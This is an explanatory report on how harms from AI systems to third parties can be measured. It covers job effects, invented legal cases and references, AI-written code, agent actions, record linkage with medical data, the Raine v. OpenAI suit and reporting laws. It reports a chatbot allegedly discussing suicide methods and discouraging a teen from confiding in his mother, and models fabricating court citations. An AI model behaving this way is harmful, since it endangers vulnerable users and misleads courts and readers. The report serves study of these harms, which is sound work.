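A job applicant who gets no reply cannot tell whether the firm chose someone else, stopped hiring or gave the work to an AI system, but economists can look for a pattern across many employers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the American payroll company ADP. They first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later.

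Researchers followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They matched job titles to occupations, ranked the occupations by how susceptible their tasks were to language models, and divided them into five groups. They then compared changes in employment by age across the groups since ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to starting levels, employment in the exposed groups ended about 19% lower than in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, which makes a general slump in the exposed occupations a less likely explanation. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, so a count of layoffs would have missed it.

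The researchers used published statistics from Anthropic's logs of Claude conversations to separate occupations in which people mostly had Claude do tasks for them from those in which it mostly assisted them. Young workers' employment fell in the first kind of occupation but not in the second, which was visible only in the payroll data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline in young workers' employment. In the occupations most exposed to AI, this employment had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall began before ChatGPT existed, and its first 13 points only reversed the pandemic gain. In Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the drop in junior hiring to six months before ChatGPT's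 launch and argues that firms have less reason to hire beginners who will work from home.

The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. The stroke example had the same problem, because skipped doses could have been either a confounder or a result of the chatbot's advice.

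The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, so the effect may be real but concentrated in office work.

Other studies have conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US government records of employers and their workers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in a household survey. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (HeadTopics, 2026) covers research by Statistics Canada. *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (Infobae, 2026) describes results from Germany's ifo Institute and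 the EU agency Eurofound. *The Bottom Rung* (Foundation for American Innovation) summarises a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard.

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | Americans aged 22 to 24 | Employment fell 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations over ten quarters |
| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22 to 25 | Unemployment was 7.3% in summer 2026, within its range since 2022 |
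| Statistics Canada | Canadians aged 15 to 29 | Hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs AI could more easily replace |
| ifo | Germans aged 20 to 24 | Full-time employment in highly exposed occupations fell 14% |
| Eurofound | Mainly people aged 15 to 29 in the EU | No evidence that AI hit the young disproportionately |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations | No effect on earnings or hours |

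The findings of Brynjolfsson and colleagues and of Fairlie and Wu can both be right, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café is missing from the software payroll and is not unemployed. The Danish researchers linked workers' survey answers to official records of their pay and hours. This is a good way to measure effects on people who have jobs, but it would not detect someone whom no firm had hired.

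The Canadian figures are harder to reconcile with the payroll study, because hiring in Canada fell more where exposure was low. Interest rates could also explain part of the American decline. Tucker estimates they account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but they do not explain the sudden drop in hiring after ChatGPT's launch.

Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not would be a more direct test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because ADP had removed the firms' identities. Even with that information, they would have to account for the possibility that successful firms buy more AI and also hire more people. The economist Anders Humlum says in Infobae that the firms spending the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most.

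### Matching the harm to the source

Relatives can also report harm that the police never hear about, such as threats or a broken relationship. For the other harms, the most useful source depends on who can recognise the damage.

| Harm to a third party | What the provider's log may contain | Best outside source | What that source can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | The request and the image, unless the user ran the model privately | Victim surveys for frequency; hotlines for new patterns | Victims who never learn of the image |
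| Serious violence | Delusions, hostility or questions about weapons | Police investigations, inquests and forensic assessments that examine the chats | Cases in which nobody looks for a chatbot |
| Threats or conflict at home | One person's side of the story | Interviews with relatives and household surveys | People too frightened to answer |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | The tasks people give to AI | Payroll and government employment records | The reason a firm did not hire |
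| Missed growth after a doctor loses skill | Nothing from examinations without AI | Trials and audits of examinations without AI | Which patients the loss of skill affected |

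## What happens when AI outputs are copied into other systems?

People who never used a chatbot can also encounter its answers, as text or code in somebody else's work. Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot for a paragraph on housing costs, and the answer cites a paper that does not exist. The provider's log contains the exact words, the account and the time, but the false reference becomes harder to link to that log each time someone reuses the paragraph.

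| Step | What happens to the paragraph | What still links it to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting | The consultant copies it into a report | The wording, but no longer the account or the time |
| Editing | A colleague rewrites it, and a second chatbot shortens it | The false reference and a few phrases |
| Storage | The firm publishes the report under its own name | The same, if the provider still has the chat |
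| Reuse | A student copies the reference into a thesis | The title of the invented paper |

Someone who doubts the reference in the thesis would have to trace it to the report, then to the consultant, and then to one of two chatbots. Publishers can correct a document without tracing its errors that far. According to a note quoted in Willison (2025), a new version of a report about the Australian government replaced the 4 July 2025 version twelve weeks later and corrected errors in the references and in the summary of a court case.

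### Searching old outputs and adding watermarks

Once someone has found a false reference, a provider could search its stored outputs for it. An invented title is a good search term because it should not appear anywhere else, whereas a common piece of code would match thousands of chats. But the search fails if the user has deleted the chat, if another company's model wrote the text, or if the model ran on the user's own computer. It can also find the wrong person, because a court clerk who pastes a suspicious brief into a chatbot to check it puts the same false citation into the log.

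Providers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary text, about 100 of every 200 words would come from the favoured half. A watermarked passage of that length might have 130, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would reach by chance. If an editor then replaces half the words, the expected number falls to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach by chance. A 15-word reference is too short to test.

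A second chatbot that rewrites a watermarked passage can remove the watermark or add its own. An intact watermark shows only that a certain model wrote the words, not whether they are true. Detectors that look for an AI style instead of a watermark also have trouble with edited text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%.

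### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The main public database of such incidents is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The October total included 1,492 cases from the United States. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed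 that a party had used AI, but does not cover the wider set of false citations.

Other collections use different inclusion rules. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Law360 Canada (2026) describes a search for Canadian decisions involving non-existent cases, whatever their source. The search found 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. Courts found or presumed AI responsible in 82 and could not settle the question in the other 29.

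Courts seldom learn which AI model generated a fake case. By Vaquill's count, 587 of the US entries involve lawyers, and in 466 of those (79%) the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. Where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000.

Opposing lawyers often find the false citations and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Neither check is reliable. In a case described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the opposing lawyer admitted that he had not looked up the cases cited against his client. Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia trial judge sided with a party who seemed to have relied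 on invented cases, and that an appeal court overturned the order.

Charlotin's database gives the date of the decision but not of the filing, so it cannot be used to measure how long it takes to find an error. Once a case is over, hardly anyone has a reason to look up its citations, so an error that nobody has found by then will probably stay hidden.

There is no good rate of human citation errors to compare against either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) say that invented citations were rare before AI, and give an example from 2009. Smaller mistakes were more common. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they report that their checking program found more than ten mistakes, such as a wrong volume number, in briefs from before the AI era.

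### What 1,000 known cases could mean

Nobody knows what share of false citations ends up in the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) says many do not because lawyers and judges fail to spot them, judges who spot them may not mention them in a decision, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online. The next table shows the total number of bad filings that 1,000 known ones would imply at different catch rates.

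| Share that courts catch and record | Bad filings in total | Bad filings nobody recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,111 | 111 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 19,000 |

If courts caught 90% of false citations, they would have the problem largely under control, but if they caught only 5%, almost all would go unnoticed. As with mentions of chatbots in hospital notes, the number of known cases can also rise simply because judges become more watchful.

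One audit suggests that busy courts can miss many errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided by default, which normally means that the defendant never responded. In 4% of the cases, the filings had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and in 32% they had errors that needed correcting before judgment. The study was not about AI errors, and these cases had no opponent to point out mistakes. It also covered only claims that the court had granted, so it cannot show what share of defective claims the court caught.

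A rate would also require the number of filings that people wrote with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But the detector they used flagged from 10% to 98% of those complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers chose between settings by using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing. Their estimate is probably too low, because carefully edited AI text looks less like those examples.

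The number of filings is changing too. According to *Pro Se Automation*, people without a lawyer brought 16.8% of US federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) in fiscal year 2025, up from about 11% historically. They account for 885 of the US entries in Charlotin's database. The number of entries could therefore rise even if each AI-assisted filing were no worse than before.

### False references in research papers

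Research papers are easier to audit, because databases list most real publications. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. The team searched for each cited title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar.

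Some references to real works go unmatched because the databases lack the work or software misreads the title. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier level as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. They projected 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

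This method supplies the human comparison that the court databases lack, but it cannot identify which references are false. It would also count titles that went unmatched for any other reason that became more common after 2022, such as slower indexing of new work.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' figures with much lower ones from an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million biomedical references that had an identification number. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the number did not match the cited work and they could not find its title elsewhere. They found 4,046 fabricated references, or about 4 per 100,000, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 270 per 100,000 (0.27%).

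Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* figure is an average from January 2023 to February 2026, and false references became more common over that period. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a false reference, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The audit also skipped references without an identification number, and references invented by a model may not have one. According to *Practical Neurology*, the auditors estimated how many of the references they flagged were false, but not how many false references they missed.

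Outside auditors found most of these errors, often long after publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the paper when a journal published it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that, as of February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit. Many of those publishers may not have known about the errors before the audit.

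Automatic checkers find most false references but also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had other problems. The most sensitive checker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. At the same rates, if 27 of 10,000 references were false, it would find about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Somebody therefore has to check the flags by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed that 30 were invented.

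Copying can also corrupt the sources that auditors rely on. Google Scholar creates entries for works it detects only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. They accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented title would have passed their test if enough authors had copied it.

### Estimating AI text from word counts

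Researchers can estimate how much text AI wrote without judging any single document. They choose words that models use more often than people do and measure how common those words have become. If a word appears in a share *h* of human texts, *a* of AI texts and *o* of the texts under study, the estimated share of AI texts is

(*o* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*).

The result depends heavily on *h* and *a*, both of which change over time. In this invented example, the word appears in 4% of the texts under study.

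| Assumption | Human texts with the word | AI texts with the word | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rates still hold | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| People have picked up the word | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Newer models use it less | 2% | 7% | 40% |

Counting many marker words reduces random error, but not the bias caused by changes in people's writing habits or in the models. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which looks for AI drafting in complaints to US courts, combines marker words with sentence length and vocabulary variety. It subtracts the share of complaints that already scored high before public AI tools existed, and calls the result a proxy, not a detector.

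*AI-assisted peer review* cites an estimate that models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. This estimate measures exposure rather than harm, and it includes reviews that AI made clearer. Zhao and colleagues found that research fields with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that AI is the main cause of the rise in invented references.

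### Flaws in AI-written software

In a laboratory test of AI-written code, researchers give a model programming tasks in which a known kind of flaw is possible, then check the code for that flaw. They know who wrote every line, and they can set human programmers the same tasks for comparison. But nobody uses the code, so the test measures the model's error rate, not harm. Suppose 20 of 100 generated programs have a security flaw. If reviewers catch 15 and attackers can reach only two of the other five, the laboratory rate is ten times the rate of exploitable flaws in live systems.

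In live systems, it is hard to tell whether an AI wrote a given piece of code. Programmers usually keep their code in a system that records who last changed each line and when. If a programmer pastes in a chatbot's code, the system records the programmer's name. Some coding assistants add a note that they contributed, but users can remove it, and the history may be lost when someone copies the code into another project. Public registers of software vulnerabilities describe the flaw and the affected versions, but normally don't record whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line.

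A colleague may find a flaw within minutes during review, while a security researcher or an attacker may find it years later. The share of flaws that nobody finds is unknown for human code as well as AI code. A fair comparison also has to allow for the age of the code. If attackers and researchers have had five years to find flaws in a firm's human-written code but only six months for its AI-written code, the AI code will look safer than it is. Auditors could avoid this by taking human and AI code from the same month and examining both without knowing which is which.

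### Changes made by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can alter an outside system directly. Suppose an agent at a medical wholesaler changes the stock level at which the firm reorders syringes from 500 boxes to 50. The provider's log contains the tool call, which is the agent's instruction to the stock system, and a reply confirming only that the system saved the change. Three months later the firm runs out of syringes, and a clinic has to cancel appointments.

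Staff would probably look first at recent orders. If the agent worked through an employee's account, the stock system's history might list the change under that employee's name. Stein and colleagues recommend that agents output identifiers showing other companies that an agent is involved and which developer is accountable for it. If the stock system stored the identifier with the old and new values, an investigator could find the right entry in the provider's log. To find mistakes that nobody has complained about, the firm would have to review a random sample of the agent's changes some months later, along with a sample of staff changes.

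### Are careless users to blame?

Many lawyers would say that users cause these harms, because anyone can look up a case before citing it. Some of the behaviour is hard to excuse. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited another in the next sentence. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to correct false quotations his clerk had found in a draft, then filed the result without reading it.

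But the rate of false citations also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early versions were false, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o in 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one false one 12% of the time with that version of GPT-4o and 49% of the time with GPT-5.1. An equally careless lawyer would therefore get into trouble far more often with GPT-5.1. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in tools made for lawyers.

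The two causes also interact. In *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (OPB, 2026), Charlotin says the problem exists because AI is "just too good — but not perfect". If a model gets 6% of citations wrong and users check 80% of them, 1.2% of citations are false when they reach the court. If a better model gets 1% wrong but users check only 20%, the figure is still 0.8%.

Providers cannot see how many citations users checked, nor do courts know how many false ones users removed before filing. To test whether a better model or stricter rules for lawyers helped, a court would have to check the citations in random samples of filings from before and after the change. Part of this work can be done with free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project, which compare citations with real court records, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court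 Records*. Liu and colleagues' program caught nearly all the non-existent cases in their test but often missed wrong page numbers.

The same audit would also supply the missing catch rate. Suppose auditors check 2,000 filings and find invented cases in 20, of which judges had noticed and recorded 3. The catch rate would be 15%, and 1,000 known bad filings would imply about 6,700 in total. But with only 20 bad filings in the sample, the true catch rate could be from 3% to 38%. A court system would need a much larger sample to tell whether its judges were getting better at spotting invented cases.

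## Can providers' records be joined with outside data, and who can require it?

An auditor can check a fabricated citation against a court database without help from the model's provider. The hypothetical stroke case is harder because the provider has the conversation of 2 March, the hospital has the admission of 8 April, and neither record alone can show whether the answer mattered. Record linkage, which means joining records about the same person from separate sources, would give an investigator both.

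Suppose researchers link the chats of 20,000 patients on blood thinners to their hospital files. Half of the patients received a firm answer about stopping the tablets and half a weaker one. Researchers need both sources to compare stroke rates between the groups, because the chat logs don't record strokes and the hospital files don't record the chatbot's answers. The linked data might show 40 strokes after the firm answer and 60 after the weaker one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. Linkage also does not remove confounders, since patients who had already decided to stop may have pressed the chatbot until it gave a weaker answer. Pharmacy records could help by showing who was already collecting tablets late before the chat.

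### Asking users inside the product

A provider can learn about some outcomes by asking its users. The app could message the man some months later to ask whether he had stopped his tablets and whether he had been ill since. The provider would already have the advice on file, unless he had deleted the chat.

People with the worst outcomes are often the least likely to reply to a survey. Suppose a provider asks 10,000 users, of whom 60 have had a stroke. If 5% of the stroke patients and 20% of the others reply, the provider will hear of 3 strokes in 1,991 replies, or 0.15%, which is a quarter of the true rate. The provider can compare the earlier chats of people who replied with those of people who did not, but it still cannot tell which of the people who did not reply had a stroke.

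In research with MIT published in 2025, OpenAI combined an automated analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with a survey of more than 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot. A survey of current users is unlikely to reach people who quit ChatGPT after a bad experience, and people with strong feelings about it may be more likely to answer. The results may therefore represent the respondents better than users in general. Trials have less of this problem because participants agree in advance to return for follow-up.

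### Linking chats to medical records

Patients can also export their own chats and let researchers compare them with their medical records. In January, UCSF (2026) announced such a project with Stanford University. Researchers plan to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness with their psychiatric history and treatment records. According to López González, they want to understand how chatbot use may affect these patients and to find markers in the chats that could predict an acute crisis. Companies might then restrict a user's access or, for children, alert the parents.

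The announcement said the study would start later in 2026 but did not give the number of patients or mention a comparison group. The two universities do not appear to have published any results. Treatment records would add dated diagnoses and medication changes, which helped Pierre and colleagues judge the relapse of the woman treated at UCSF. But a marker that distinguishes patients in crisis from other patients may work badly among ordinary users, very few of whom are in crisis.

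Linking chat logs to hospital records could also reveal chatbot use that staff never wrote down. But patients who hide their chats from a doctor may also refuse to donate them, and some patients will have deleted them.

For larger numbers, a trusted intermediary such as a national statistics office could match the records in four steps.

1. The provider and the hospital each send the intermediary names, dates of birth and a reference number, but no chats or diagnoses.
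2. The intermediary finds the records that belong to the same person and gives each pair a random code.
3. The provider and the hospital send their data under that code, without names, to a secure computer.
4. Researchers analyse the data there, and staff check every table before it leaves.

The intermediary then has the names but not the content, which goes to the researchers without names. Chats complicate this because people type names, addresses and employers into them. The provider could send only the date, the topic, the length of the chat and a label for the kind of advice, but then the researchers would depend on the provider's classifier.

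Matching chatbot accounts to medical records is also harder than matching records between two hospitals, because an account may have only an email address and a nickname. Wrong matches usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose 0.6% of chatbot users have a stroke, compared with 0.4% of similar patients. If 20% of the accounts are matched to the wrong patient, the measured rate among users falls to 0.56%, and a fifth of the difference disappears.

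Stein and colleagues describe a way to avoid matching individuals. Companies could report how much people use AI in each region, and analysts could compare this with regional outcomes. This reveals far less about individuals, but regions with heavy use may also have younger residents or better hospitals, which could also affect outcomes. The analysts also could not tell whether the people who fell ill were the ones who used the chatbot.

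Approved researchers can work with the provider's data directly, as the outside groups that studied Claude conversations did in 2026. But the privacy rules that kept those groups from reading the chats also prevented them from linking the data to outside records, because aggregate results such as percentages can't be matched to individual patients.

### The evidence in Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit can join chats with outside evidence without the company's agreement. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length. He began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later told it about suicidal thoughts and several attempts, which he said only ChatGPT knew about. In the quoted replies, the chatbot sometimes suggested that he seek help,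 but it also discussed methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a suicide note.

Using the same log, OpenAI said in its answer to the complaint that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both descriptions can be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and give dangerous information in the same conversation. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says the complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

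OpenAI had the user's messages but could not tell from them alone that he had died. His mother found him, and his parents discovered the conversations by searching his devices. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden without that search.

Relatives can also check what he wrote about other people. He told ChatGPT that he had tried to show his mother a mark on his neck and that she had said nothing, but only she can say whether she saw it. OpenAI's answer relies on similar statements that he had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT and that people had ignored his cries for help. Medical records, relatives and friends could support or contradict these statements.

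Much of the complaint, including some of its numbers, is still unproven. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but scored his last photograph, of a noose, at 0% risk. The complaint presents these results as real-time tracking by OpenAI. But the family filed it before OpenAI had to hand over internal records, and their lawyers could have produced the scores themselves with the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. OpenAI's internal records would show what its systems detected while he was alive.

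The family has since made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase use, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit* reports the family's claim that, after a change in February 2025, he went from dozens of chats a day to 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. At that rate, ten days in April would produce about 510 such chats, more than the 377 flagged messages that the original complaint reported over seven months, so the two counts must use different definitions. The increase would also be consistent with his illness getting worse for other reasons.

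OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The transcripts can show what it told him, and outside evidence can show how he was before and during those months, but neither can show directly what he would have done without ChatGPT.

### What other lawsuits can add

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including this one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Such cases cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is, because they include only people who found the chats, suspected a connection and found a lawyer.

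A court could also dismiss the product liability claims without deciding whether the chats hurt anyone, if it finds that ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that product liability law covers products, not services, and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

New cases still help show what kinds of harm to look for. In one suit, which resembles the invented stroke case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A transcript could confirm the schedule, but the court would need medical evidence to establish whether she followed it and whether that killed her.

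Lawsuits can also give people who never had an account a way to seek the records. In the Greenwich case, the estates of Suzanne Adams and of her son are suing separately. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the son's case to continue alongside his mother's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to Adams was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged her son's suicide.

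State governments have similar powers when they sue. Eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent findings of harm.

### Legal duties to report or share data

Most laws that require companies to report harm are triggered by something the company already knows. The table covers the main EU and Californian duties and describes the Californian laws as enacted in 2025.

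| Law | Who has to do what | What triggers the duty | If the provider never learns of a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report to a national authority or, in some cases, the EU's AI Office | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | No report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers report to the AI Office | A serious incident | No report, though the code of practice tells signatories to look for incidents |
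| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators report to the Office of Suicide Prevention | The calendar: once a year from July 2027 | A report is still due, but it need not cover outcomes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers report to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | No report |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines give data to vetted researchers | An approved request | Researchers can still obtain data |

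The AI Act's broad definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health. A stroke after bad advice could qualify. But under SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), only providers of high-risk systems have to report. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. High-risk systems include those for hiring and some medical devices, but usually not a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about bruises.

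In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. The amending regulation (EUR-Lex), known as the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and the provisions it left unchanged have applied since 2 August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 73 appears to cover no systems until the definition of a high-risk system applies. Even then, the rules will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

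Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both a model and the system built on it generally reports incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office can also order the company to explain its systems and to keep any data needed to check compliance, with daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. An order to keep data could preserve chats that would otherwise disappear after 30 days. However, the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so medical researchers cannot generally use these powers to get the logs.

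Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to meet this duty. Signatories agree to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to health within 15 days. They also agree to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and others to report incidents. A company that did this would find a published case like the bromide poisoning, but not a stroke that nobody had connected with a chatbot.

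California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information. If referrals doubled, readers could not tell whether more users were in danger or the detector had become more sensitive, or what happened to users after they were referred.

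SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, but one person's stroke after poor advice would not count.

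The Digital Services Act comes closest to a right to investigate harms that a company has not noticed. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data they need to study systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to physical or mental well-being. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Article 40 covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is such a service or part of one. To join the platform's data with hospital records, researchers would need separate permission to use those records.

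A duty to report only the incidents a company knows about gives it a reason not to look for them. A provider that asks 10,000 users about their health may discover incidents it has to report, while a rival that asks nobody has nothing to report. Voluntary sharing has a related weakness. Stein and colleagues point out that it depends on goodwill, so the companies that share most may not be typical.

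### The case against wider linkage

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A file that joins those conversations to diagnoses would be more sensitive than either record alone. Removing names may not prevent someone from being identified if they have described their job, village and divorce.

Courts have already weighed privacy concerns in a copyright dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a judge upheld an order to give news organisations 20 million anonymised logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, OpenAI had argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. A confidentiality order restricts what the recipients can do with the data, and the law firm Anderson Kill notes that temporary and deleted chats were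 exempt. These protections make sense for a copyright case, but anonymisation also removes the identifiers that researchers would need to match a user's chats to a record of a stroke.

Relatives can lose privacy as well. TechCrunch reports that in the Raine case, OpenAI asked for a list of everyone who attended the boy's memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. His family called the request harassment. Other families might not sue if they expect similar requests.

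People in distress may also stop using a chatbot if they think a hospital or parent could see their conversations, especially the many young people who keep such chats secret. Nobody appears to have measured how many users would leave because of linkage, or whether they would turn to a person, another chatbot or nobody. Their departure would also make distress look less common in the data. If 1,000 of 10,000 users are at risk and half of those 1,000 leave, the share at risk falls from 10% to 5.3% without anyone getting better.

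Matching records to the wrong person could do more direct harm. It might attach one person's suicidal messages to another's medical file, and a shared account might lead a hospital to suspect the wrong member of a family. Automatic alerts carry a similar risk, since many alerts for something as rare as psychosis would be false alarms.

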